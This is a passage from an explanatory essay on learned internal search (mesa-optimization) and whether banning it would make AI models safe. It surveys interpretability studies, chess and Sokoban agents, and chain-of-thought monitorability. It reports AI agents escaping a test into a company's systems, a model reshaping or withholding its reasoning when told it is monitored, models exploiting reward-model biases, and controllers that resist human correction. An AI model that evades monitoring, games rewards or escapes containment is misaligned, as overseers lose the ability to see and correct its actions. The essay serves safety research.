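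Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their labels on the whole network. Repeatedly erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a different action that the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of trials. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of extension weights and the same competition between channels in four other networks they had trained separately.

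The algorithm resembles the one in the hand-built maze network, which searches breadth-first by spreading activity one cell per layer. The hand-built network did not show whether training would produce such a search. Here training produced a similar but more sophisticated algorithm, which works from both ends and can abandon a route. The architecture helped, though, because it has a memory in the shape of the board and applies the same weights at every square, which suits finding routes through a grid.

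### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

The Sokoban network clearly has candidates, the competing pieces of route, and a procedure that extends, prunes and selects them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers do exist and cite this network as an example. For the objective, they point to the activity in the path channels, which acts somewhat like an estimate of how good each move would be. Targets raise this activity, obstacles lower it, and the competition between channels favours the higher value.

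They also found a small mismatch between how the network chooses routes and what it was rewarded for. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so the reward favours short solutions, but the path channels don't encode length. The network tends to take shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner and so win the competition. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it fits the 2019 account, in which training selects for behaviour without determining the objective that produces it.

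The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker than the evidence for candidates and a procedure. In A*, the destination is a separate input and a formula scores each route. The Sokoban network also represents the target locations separately, and its routes change if the targets change. But the aim of getting boxes onto targets is spread across the weights that start, extend and suppress routes, and the preference for short routes isn't represented at all. An overseer who insisted on finding a separate objective might therefore approve a network that searches for plans and carries them out, which is a good reason not to read this part of the definition too strictly.

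Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model has no board where researchers can look for future moves, so its plans would be harder to find. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced how the features influenced one another and the output. They then tested their explanation by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original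 model.

Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step that it did not write down, although the researchers found that it also used a shortcut from the question to the answer.

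The poem experiment is closer to planning. The model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed both features and activated one for "green" instead, the probability of the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. The choice of rhyme at the line break therefore influences a word several tokens later.

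This shows that the model can represent more than one possible ending and prepare for one of them, but not that it drafts a line for each ending and compares the results. The sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot could just add to the score for "rabbit". That would be like a classifier giving the highest score to one label, which Hubinger and colleagues don't count as optimization. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the relevant features. More generally, they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases come from its successes.

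*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku as qualitative and proposes much simpler ways to measure planning, which it applies to rhymes and question answering. The paper uses "implicit planning" to mean that a model may choose its next token to prepare for a later token that it predicts. This is a weaker condition than search, because a model could meet it by predicting one likely ending and writing towards it, without considering alternatives or having any objective beyond plausible text.

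### Unspoken intermediate steps

Searching for a plan within one forward pass requires somewhere to hold intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, provides evidence of something that could serve this purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

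J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector of activations in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t affects h_final,t′. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts captures an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one particular text. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and passing the result to the output stage gives a ranked list of words.

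These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". On other prompts, it showed that the model had recognized a bug in some code or the biological function of a protein. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such word directions can describe. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

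This suggests that harder reasoning depends on intermediate steps that don't appear in the text. These could include the candidates and scores of an internal search, but a chain of inference that considers no alternatives also needs intermediate steps. The Dallas example is one such chain, going from city to state to capital without weighing one state against another.

Some results concern a model's objectives. In a model that had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used for training, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias". In one trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words could help an overseer who suspects hidden intentions. But to show that a model meets the 2019 definition, the overseer would also need to find a process that uses such a representation to rank possible outputs. A model can represent the concept of reward without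 searching for outputs that would earn it, much as the chess predictor described earlier represents winning to forecast someone else's moves.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers had earlier claimed to find a very different kind of optimization in transformers. A language model given a few examples of a task in its prompt can often do the task for a new case without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*. In Taufeeque and colleagues' summary, the argument is that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their input and therefore mesa-optimize the regression loss.

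A small calculation shows how a forward pass could do this. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of inputs x_i and outputs y_i, followed by a new input x_q. A linear model with weights w predicts w·x. Gradient descent on the loss ½ Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)², starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives w = η Σ_i y_i x_i after one step. Its prediction for the new input is

ŷ_q = η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum exactly. It compares the new input with each earlier input, weights each earlier output by how well the two inputs match, and adds the results. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η is 0.2, then w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. Later layers can take further steps by working on the remaining errors.

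The calculation shows only that a transformer could work like this. Jenner and colleagues note that much of the research on in-context learning evaluates behaviour without examining the mechanism. Behaviour alone often can't identify the algorithm, as with the two programs that solve linear equations. They add that work on learned optimization has mostly used simple problems and models trained specially for research, each of which could solve its task with a single simple algorithm. A language model continuing a pattern in ordinary text might do something else.

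Researchers also disagree about what the finding would mean if it held. Taufeeque and colleagues say in-context regression does not amount to agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues consider in-context regression quite a different algorithm from look-ahead, because it learns from examples in the input and doesn't work out the consequences of future moves.

### Whether the condition should forbid in-context learning

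A transformer that takes many gradient steps on a regression problem might qualify as an optimizer on a literal reading of the 2019 definition. The candidates are the possible values of w, the procedure is gradient descent, and the objective is the squared error on the examples. The case is weaker for a single step, because the network then computes one sum and never scores a second value of w.

The no-optimizer condition was meant to exclude models that pick their outputs because of what those outputs will lead to, whereas regression picks w because it fits examples already in the prompt. A better fit makes the model's prediction more accurate without giving the model any reason to influence what happens next. Similarly, a chess predictor may search for a player's best move only to forecast what the player will do. The broad version of the condition would forbid both the fitting and the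 search. If language models learn from their prompts this way, it would also forbid a large part of what makes them useful. The narrow version, which forbids only search that selects outputs for their consequences, would allow both.

The distinction is less clear when the prompt contains rewards. Jenner and colleagues also cite work on networks that learn to do reinforcement learning in context. Suppose an agent's input records its past actions and the reward each one earned, and it uses this record to find actions that earn more. The agent is then fitting a way of acting, judged by rewards that its outputs affect. If it compares possible actions by their expected reward, it does what the narrow version of the condition is supposed to forbid, even though it uses some of the same mechanisms as regression. An overseer would therefore have to check what a model fits in context and how it uses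 the result, rather than accept or reject in-context learning as a whole.

### From small networks to frontier models

The clearest results come from games with exact rules, where planning obviously helps and researchers know roughly what a plan should look like. In Leela and the Sokoban networks, researchers also knew where to look, because both architectures keep separate activations for each square. Researchers looking for a plan to manage a project or deceive an evaluator would have no such squares to guide them, and the plan might use concepts that nobody has thought to test for.

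Training doesn't always produce a neat algorithm, even when one exists. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that networks can do arithmetic with collections of heuristics instead of a general method. A more capable model therefore need not contain a larger version of the Sokoban planner. But it may still have learned to plan, since the Sokoban networks did so without anyone supplying a planner.

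*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that commercial models use intermediate steps and can prepare for later words, but don't show a process that generates several plans, scores them against an objective and acts on the best one. The methods used so far recover only part of what these models compute, so failing to find such a process is weak evidence that there isn't one. Taufeeque and colleagues say that modern AI agents appear to reason but that nobody has resolved whether they internally optimize a goal.

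Much of a frontier model's reasoning also happens in text that it writes before answering. Sandmann and colleagues mention a view of reasoning models in which the language model guides a search over possible chains of thought, and further training then builds the successful chains into its weights. Leela learned in a similar way: its network trained on the results of tree search and developed some look-ahead. Researchers could test whether the same thing happens in language models, but current evidence does not settle it.

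## Whether capable models can do without internal search

The networks that play chess and Sokoban show that training can produce at least parts of a planner, but not how much worse a network would do without one. The no-optimizer condition is practical only if the difference is small. Researchers have mostly argued from general principles about how large it is, although chess provides a partial test.

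### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues expected search to develop partly because it can handle varied situations. Besides their model of a training budget spread over many kinds of situation, they gave an example from evolution. A plant relies on responses that evolution tuned in advance, which have to be simple because the world is so varied. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response on the spot, even to something none of its ancestors met.

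Their other reason was compactness, which could matter even if training used only a single maze. A route with 100,000 left-or-right turns takes 100,000 bits to write down, while a page of code for finding routes takes about 16,000, so a strong preference for short descriptions might produce a general maze solver. Compression only helps when there is structure to exploit, so a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from it.

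Hubinger and colleagues also saw a reason to expect that capable models could do without internal search. Developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favours doing the work during training and giving the model well-tuned rules of thumb. But they thought this approach was already failing in chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs used a hand-written tree search. They suggested that if an ordinary reinforcement learning network learned to play chess well, it would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search.

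### What search costs

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that the compactness argument ignores computing time. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is extremely short, but at a billion shuffles a second it would take about 77 years, on average, to sort 20 items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is usually worth more than the computer's.

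Gradient descent works under a different constraint because the computation it adjusts has a fixed size. Vendrov's illustrative figures are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. That allows 5 billion operations in total. If evaluating one plan properly takes 50 million operations, evaluating a hundred plans would use them all. The network might do better to use them to produce one good plan.

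Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument. A model limited to 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, and pick the best, but most of the optimization would then come from generating good plans to consider. Picking the best of a million supplies only about 20 bits of optimization.

One commenter defended the compactness argument by pointing to the number of weight settings that produce each behaviour. If each weight can take two values and one solution fixes ten fewer weights than another, then 1,024 times as many settings produce the first solution. A training run that starts from random weights is therefore more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that this needs extra assumptions about how behaviours relate to weights. He thinks gradient descent favours functions that are small in a particular mathematical sense, and these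 don't necessarily have short descriptions.

He allows that search may win on tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, because there are no shortcuts for it to compete with. An artificial game proposed in an online discussion is an extreme example. Two players start with an empty string of characters and take ten turns between them. On each turn a player adds an A or a B to the string, then replaces it with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that nobody can predict without calculating it. The first player wins if the final string begins with a 1 in binary. A player can play perfectly by calculating all 1,024 possible endings, but has no basis for choosing a move without calculating any. Cryptographers designed the hash to have no patterns, so few useful tasks resemble this game.

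Vendrov also limits his conclusion to search. He thinks gradient descent might well produce control processes, including ones that represent a desired outcome and act to reduce the distance from it.

### Search without listing every option

Wentworth replied that critics like Vendrov were picturing the wrong kind of search. He thinks of search as general problem solving, and his definition doesn't require listing candidates. Methods such as A* save an enormous amount of work by estimating the distance remaining, and one general way to produce such estimates is to drop some of the problem's constraints. If the walls in a grid maze are ignored, for example, the length of the shortest route is the number of steps across plus the number of steps down. This is quick to calculate and helps guide the search through the maze with its walls. The same method works for any destination.

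Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. Planning a long journey involves planning its stages, so a single routine that accepts any destination can handle both the journey and each stage. A network needs only one copy of such a routine, which restores some of the advantage of compactness without the network having to examine millions of plans.

Vendrov accepted that people solve problems with abstractions and analogies, and guessed that they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, but he wouldn't call this very search-like. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters a lot to a developer who has to write the condition down. If "search" means scoring large numbers of candidates, the arguments about how much computation it takes give reason to expect that most networks will do little of it anyway, and that a ban would sacrifice little capability. If it means general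 problem solving, those arguments are much weaker, and a ban would remove the ability that makes a model useful on unfamiliar problems.

### Chess without a search program

Chess should be hard to play by rules of thumb, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play chess with no tree search attached.

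The training data came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples, and the labelling would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers then learned to predict these labels. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

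The network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain that result.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. The first explanation reflects a weakness in the network. When several moves all win, it gives each a nearly 100% chance of winning and can switch between plans without finishing the game. The researchers therefore used Stockfish, a search engine for chess, to help finish some of the won games. If the network and Stockfish both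 rated the network's top five moves above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest.

They also ran a tournament between their networks and other systems, with and without tree search. Without tree search, a value network rates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best rating.

| Player | Tree search while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
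| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
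| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The systems differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons between them are rough. It is safer to compare the same system with and without search. Four hundred simulations add 440 points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. A system can beat almost any human without tree search, but search still makes it much stronger.

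One limit of this result as evidence that capable models can do without search is that the labels came from a search engine. Stockfish ran billions of searches to produce the training data, so the searching was done before training instead of during play. This doesn't violate the no-optimizer condition, which applies only to the finished network. But it does require a teacher that can search, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. For many valuable problems, such as finding a proof nobody has found yet, no teacher exists that can label the promising first steps.

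The other limit is that "without search" describes only the program around the network, and Ruoss and colleagues did not examine what happens inside it. They compared smaller networks with equal numbers of weights but different numbers of layers, because a transformer might spread the repeated steps of a search over its layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. The improvement from four to eight layers would be expected if deeper networks looked further ahead. But other calculations also need several steps, and the drop between two and four layers suggests that some of the variation comes from how well each training run went.

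Researchers found some look-ahead inside Leela's network, which also plays well without a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' network may be similar. Hubinger and colleagues could therefore still be right that a network must learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The experiment is stronger evidence for Vendrov's view that the search doesn't have to be large. In the experiment, AlphaZero's tree search evaluates hundreds of positions for each move, and a 16-layer network has far too few sequential steps to evaluate that many one at a time.

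### What general agents have to learn

Chess has one objective, so even a network that plays it perfectly needn't be able to pursue any other. Models that accept instructions, however, have to handle many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

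The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe which one it is in. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. The researchers' example is a robot that has to either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

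Given such an agent, anyone who can observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door handle works 70% of the time. One goal is for the door to open on at most k of the next 100 tries, and the other is for it to open on more than k. A competent agent will choose the second goal when k is small and switch to the first when k is near 70, and the switching point reveals the probability.

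For an outcome with a probability of one half, an agent with a δ of 0.1 has an error of at most 0.075 if it can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most 0.024 if it can handle goals with 1,001 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have learned a lot if it can do this for goals with 1,001 steps, since its error is at most 0.071. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, an agent with a δ of 0.1 that can handle 101 steps could have an error nearly five times the probability.

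Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The estimates are worse for agents that act partly at random, but the agent has to master a smaller range of goals.

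A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. An observer of such an agent can learn nothing about the probabilities, because the same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic, but a model that is myopic in Hubinger's sense can still plan a whole route.

None of this shows that a general agent has to search. The researchers say the theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would give the same estimates for a planner and for a lookup table that copied the planner's choices. In their 20-state environment, there are about 10 trillion ordered lists of ten destinations, but an agent could work through any of them without planning by using a 400-entry table of the best action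 for each combination of current state and next destination.

The theorem does mean that a capable model has less left to learn before it can search. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. Training a model to follow a wide range of instructions therefore gives it most of what a planner needs, whether or not it ever combines those parts. In environments with far more than 20 states, storing the best action for every pair of situation and goal becomes impossible, so the argument that a general procedure is more compact is strongest there.

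### Search spread over many forward passes

The discussion so far has covered what a network does in one forward pass. A language model can reread what it has written, so it can carry out a search over the course of a text even if no single pass contains one.

Suppose a language model solves a 10×10 maze by writing down one cell at a time. On each pass, it checks the neighbours of the current cell in the order up, right, down, left, and writes the first one that is open and doesn't yet appear in the text. If there isn't one, it writes the cell from which it first entered the current one. It stops at the exit. No pass compares two routes or scores anything, but the text as a whole is a depth-first search, which follows each route to its end, backs out and tries another. If the exit can be reached, the model will find it within 198 moves.

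An overseer who inspected one forward pass of this model would find only the rule, so the model would satisfy a no-optimizer condition that applied to single passes. But the objective is in the prompt, and if a user asks for a different cell, the same passes will search for that cell. The complete system therefore has the retargetability that NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for.

Reasoning models work in a less orderly way. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the company first saw in mid-2023 that it could scale up training in which language models form their own chains of thought. Such a model might write out an approach to a proof, identify a step that fails and start again from an earlier point. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture lists chain of thought as a search method, along with Monte Carlo tree search, best-of-N (generating N answers and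 keeping the best) and beam search (extending several partial answers at once and repeatedly dropping the weakest).

Agent programs add actions to this loop. A coding agent writes a program, runs tests on it, reads the errors and tries again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of fifty attempts passes. The model can produce every attempt by amortised guessing, and the tests score them. When an action can't be undone, as with sending an email, the agent is no longer trying out candidates and is closer to Demski's idea of control.

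Shah has said that the success of reasoning models doesn't change his mind about learned search. In his view, a model that gets better results by thinking for longer is very different from a model with an explicit goal inside it that engineers could find and replace. He is right that the first doesn't imply the second. But a model that thinks for longer may be enough to create the dangers that the condition was supposed to prevent, if its reasoning text contains a plan and the system carries it out.

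It isn't clear whether writing out a chain of thought makes a model more or less likely to search within a forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues expected that building search into a system by hand would reduce the benefit of learning it, and a chain of thought might have the same effect. But they also expected networks that can save intermediate results to learn complicated optimization more easily, and a chain of thought lets a model save them.

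### How legible written reasoning is now

If a model can't search within a single pass, it has to search in text, where people can read it. Ruling out search within a pass would therefore be much more valuable if the text reliably showed what the model was doing. OpenAI researchers call this monitorability, which they define as how well an observer can identify properties of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

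Written reasoning has already been useful for investigating AI agents' behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation, wrote that the work would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

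Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra along with a safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a long section on monitorability. Infobae quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports a test of whether models can change their written reasoning when told to. With chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI considers a high score undesirable because people can rely less on reasoning that a model can shape at will. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that it was being monitored. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only calls to software tools.

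These tests measure what Astra can do, and OpenAI says they don't mean that it routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the model can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. This is somewhat reassuring about search, because a long search has many intermediate results, which make it harder to carry out without writing them down. But if the model searches through tool calls, the record shows only what it tried, and an overseer has to guess why.

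More recent evidence supports this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that this kind of monitoring will soon have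 little value where it matters most.

A model that can reason without writing has more room to search within a single forward pass, though this doesn't necessarily mean it can search. As this ability grows, developers can rely less on the assumption that any serious planning will appear in the text, and a condition that rules out search within a single pass needs separate evidence from inside the network.

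### What each ban would cost

A ban on search within a single pass would probably reduce performance only slightly on most tasks, provided that the model could still write out its reasoning. The model would lose some accuracy in predicting people who plan and on problems like the hardest chess puzzles, where look-ahead within the network seems to help. Writing out the reasoning is also slower. The maze solver may need 198 separate moves, while the hand-built network that searches breadth-first can solve the same maze in one pass. That delay could rule out tasks such as steering a vehicle, which leave no time for writing. These judgements are rough, because none of the experiments compares similar networks with and without internal search.

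Enforcing a ban on internal search might also make a model worse at questions that involve no search. OpenAI found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, which suggests that ordinary improvements in training increase what a model can do in a single forward pass. A developer who wanted to keep that ability low might have to accept a model that predicts text less well.

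A ban on search by the whole system would reduce capability far more. In the coding example, allowing only one attempt lowers the chance of success from 92% to 5%. The model couldn't abandon a failed approach to a proof or generate several designs and test them. Bensinger reports that OpenAI advertised Astra for tasks including apartment hunting, which consists almost entirely of comparing options against someone's requirements. Developers who obeyed the ban would have to compete with systems that check and revise their answers, using models that could only give their first guess.

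The ban would also be hard to define. If a person asks a model for ten drafts and keeps the best one, the person and the model have together run a best-of-N search. Microscope AI relies on a similar arrangement, in which the model supplies information and people make the choices. A rule that allowed such arrangements would have to distinguish a person who compares ten drafts from a short program that does the same, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

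## Whether a model without internal search is safe

Ruling out internal search makes sense only if models without it are safe. *Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, 2020) describes a model that goes after the wrong thing without searching.

### A lander that steers by colour

Barnett's example is a simulated lunar lander that learns by reinforcement learning to touch down on a landing pad. A landing pad is any piece of ground between two flags, but during training it is also always red, so the lander can learn to find it by colour. Barnett supposes that the lander learns a switch, which is a list of cases with a fixed response to each. It repeatedly checks where the red ground is. If red ground is to the left, the lander runs its left thruster at 45% and its right thruster at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps the two settings, and if red ground is directly below,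 it runs both at 35%.

This lander never compares thruster settings, predicts where they would take it or scores the result, so it meets the no-optimizer condition. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it will fly competently to the crater. Barnett admits that a safe landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, so he suggests imagining a vehicle that drives into the crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions.

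The lander located the red ground accurately, and a better camera would only take it to the crater more reliably. This counts against calling the failure a mistaken belief about where the pad is, which better information would correct. Barnett points out that the lander can be described equally well as having the wrong goal, and that talk of mistakes is only a way for people to interpret its behaviour.

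Researchers have seen the same pattern in trained agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. It can lose its skills, which they illustrate by changing the image contrast in the video game CoinRun, or it can keep skills such as avoiding obstacles but go to the wrong place. An agent that fails in the second way might be running a search, or it might only have learned reactions like the lander's. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives further examples of this second failure, including some without reinforcement learning, and defines it without Hubinger and colleagues' assumptions about a model's internal structure.

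### How competent the failures can be

Hubinger replied to Barnett's post that simple examples like the lander are possible, but that a model still seems to need optimization to get capabilities "robust enough to pose a serious risk", though he said he was quite uncertain. His argument is the strongest defence of the condition. A model without search can't work out a new strategy in an unfamiliar situation, so its failures should be less competent than a planner's.

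Christiano, quoted in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, argues that a malign failure has to use the model's intelligence to do something actively bad. Gradient descent can make a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure therefore has to reuse a part that did something during training, under conditions that make it behave badly.

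The lander used its steering in every training flight, so it flies to the crater as skilfully as on any other flight. If the red ground were behind a ridge, and training had never included ridges, the lander would probably crash into the ridge, while a model that searched over flight paths could go around it. Hubinger's defence therefore holds when the harm requires behaviour unlike anything in training, but not when the model can do the harm by applying a practised skill to the wrong target.

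Barnett tried to show that agents built around a switch could also be very capable. The switch could call subroutines for jobs such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris, and it could still misidentify its situation. His agent is a good counterexample to the claim that misalignment always lies in the objective of a search. But he allows the subroutines to search, so the no-optimizer condition would reject the agent, and the example doesn't count against that condition.

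A commenter thought that agents with no search anywhere were possible in principle, since a large enough lookup table would be one, but probably not competitive. The commenter reasoned that people evolved to search over actions, and could have evolved to rely on bundles of heuristics instead if those had worked equally well.

This defence makes the condition less attractive in another way, because if models need search to be competent in new situations, a model without it will be less useful there as well as less dangerous. The condition is most valuable if useful work needs little improvisation and catastrophes need a lot. That is plausible for some catastrophes. A model that translates contracts mostly meets familiar problems, while a model trying to take over a company's computers would face security staff who respond to each thing it does. But a model could cause an accident at a chemical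 plant without improvising, by opening the usual valve at the wrong moment.

### Controllers that resist correction

Demski uses "controller" for a system that steers events without comparing candidates. In *Selection vs Control*, he suggests that a controller could be severely misaligned, but that it wouldn't explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a model cooperates until it can safely stop.

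Suppose a model controls the gates of a dam and has learned to keep the reading on a water gauge near a target. Silt then blocks the gauge, so it always reads a metre too low. The model closes the gates, and the water rises. If an operator opens a gate by hand, the reading is still low, so the model closes the gate again. The feedback opposes anything that moves the reading away from the target, which from outside looks like resistance to human correction, even though the model has no plan and no representation of the operator.

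One of the 2019 authors suspected that controllers are more likely than searchers to stop working when conditions change. Yet feedback can cope with some changes very well. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* notes that many feedback controllers work even when people's model of the system isn't quite correct. With a working gauge, suppose the dam controller adjusts the gates every hour by an amount that removed half of the remaining error in training. If the gates at a new dam are g times as effective, an error e becomes

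e × (1 − g/2)

after an hour. At half the effectiveness, three quarters of the error remains after one hour and about 6% after ten. The error shrinks for any g between 0 and 4. Above 4, the controller overshoots by more each time, and if g is negative, because someone has wired the gates backwards, it makes every error worse.

If the gates became half as effective, a planner that calculated one gate setting from its old model of the dam would correct only half the error. It could correct the rest by checking the gauge and planning again, but then it would be relying on feedback too. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* similarly said that planners may fail to optimize anything in the real world if their world model doesn't match it.

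The condition is easier to defend when the controller's usual way of acting stops working. If the operator cuts power to the gate motors, the controller will keep sending the same useless signal. A planner with a broad enough world model might search for another way to keep the gates closed. So the absence of search in a controller is reassuring mainly when people know what it can move and can disconnect it.

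However, a model can also search by acting. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* contrasts comparing rocks directly on a balance with recording their weights in a spreadsheet and searching the spreadsheet. Suppose the dam model can operate fifty pieces of equipment and records the gauge reading after each attempt. It could try them all and keep using whichever one moved the reading towards the target. It would find a new strategy by comparing actual outcomes rather than imagined ones. A condition that rules out planning inside the model might not cover this, even though the trials themselves could do damage.

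Search can also be spread over many simple systems. A commenter on Barnett's post gives the example of ants, which search collectively as a colony, whether or not any single ant does. Sometimes the ants follow one another in a circle, known as a death spiral, which the commenter notes isn't obvious from their basic pattern of behaviour. Inspecting a single model could likewise miss a failure that arises when many copies react to one another.

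### Harmful habits copied from searchers

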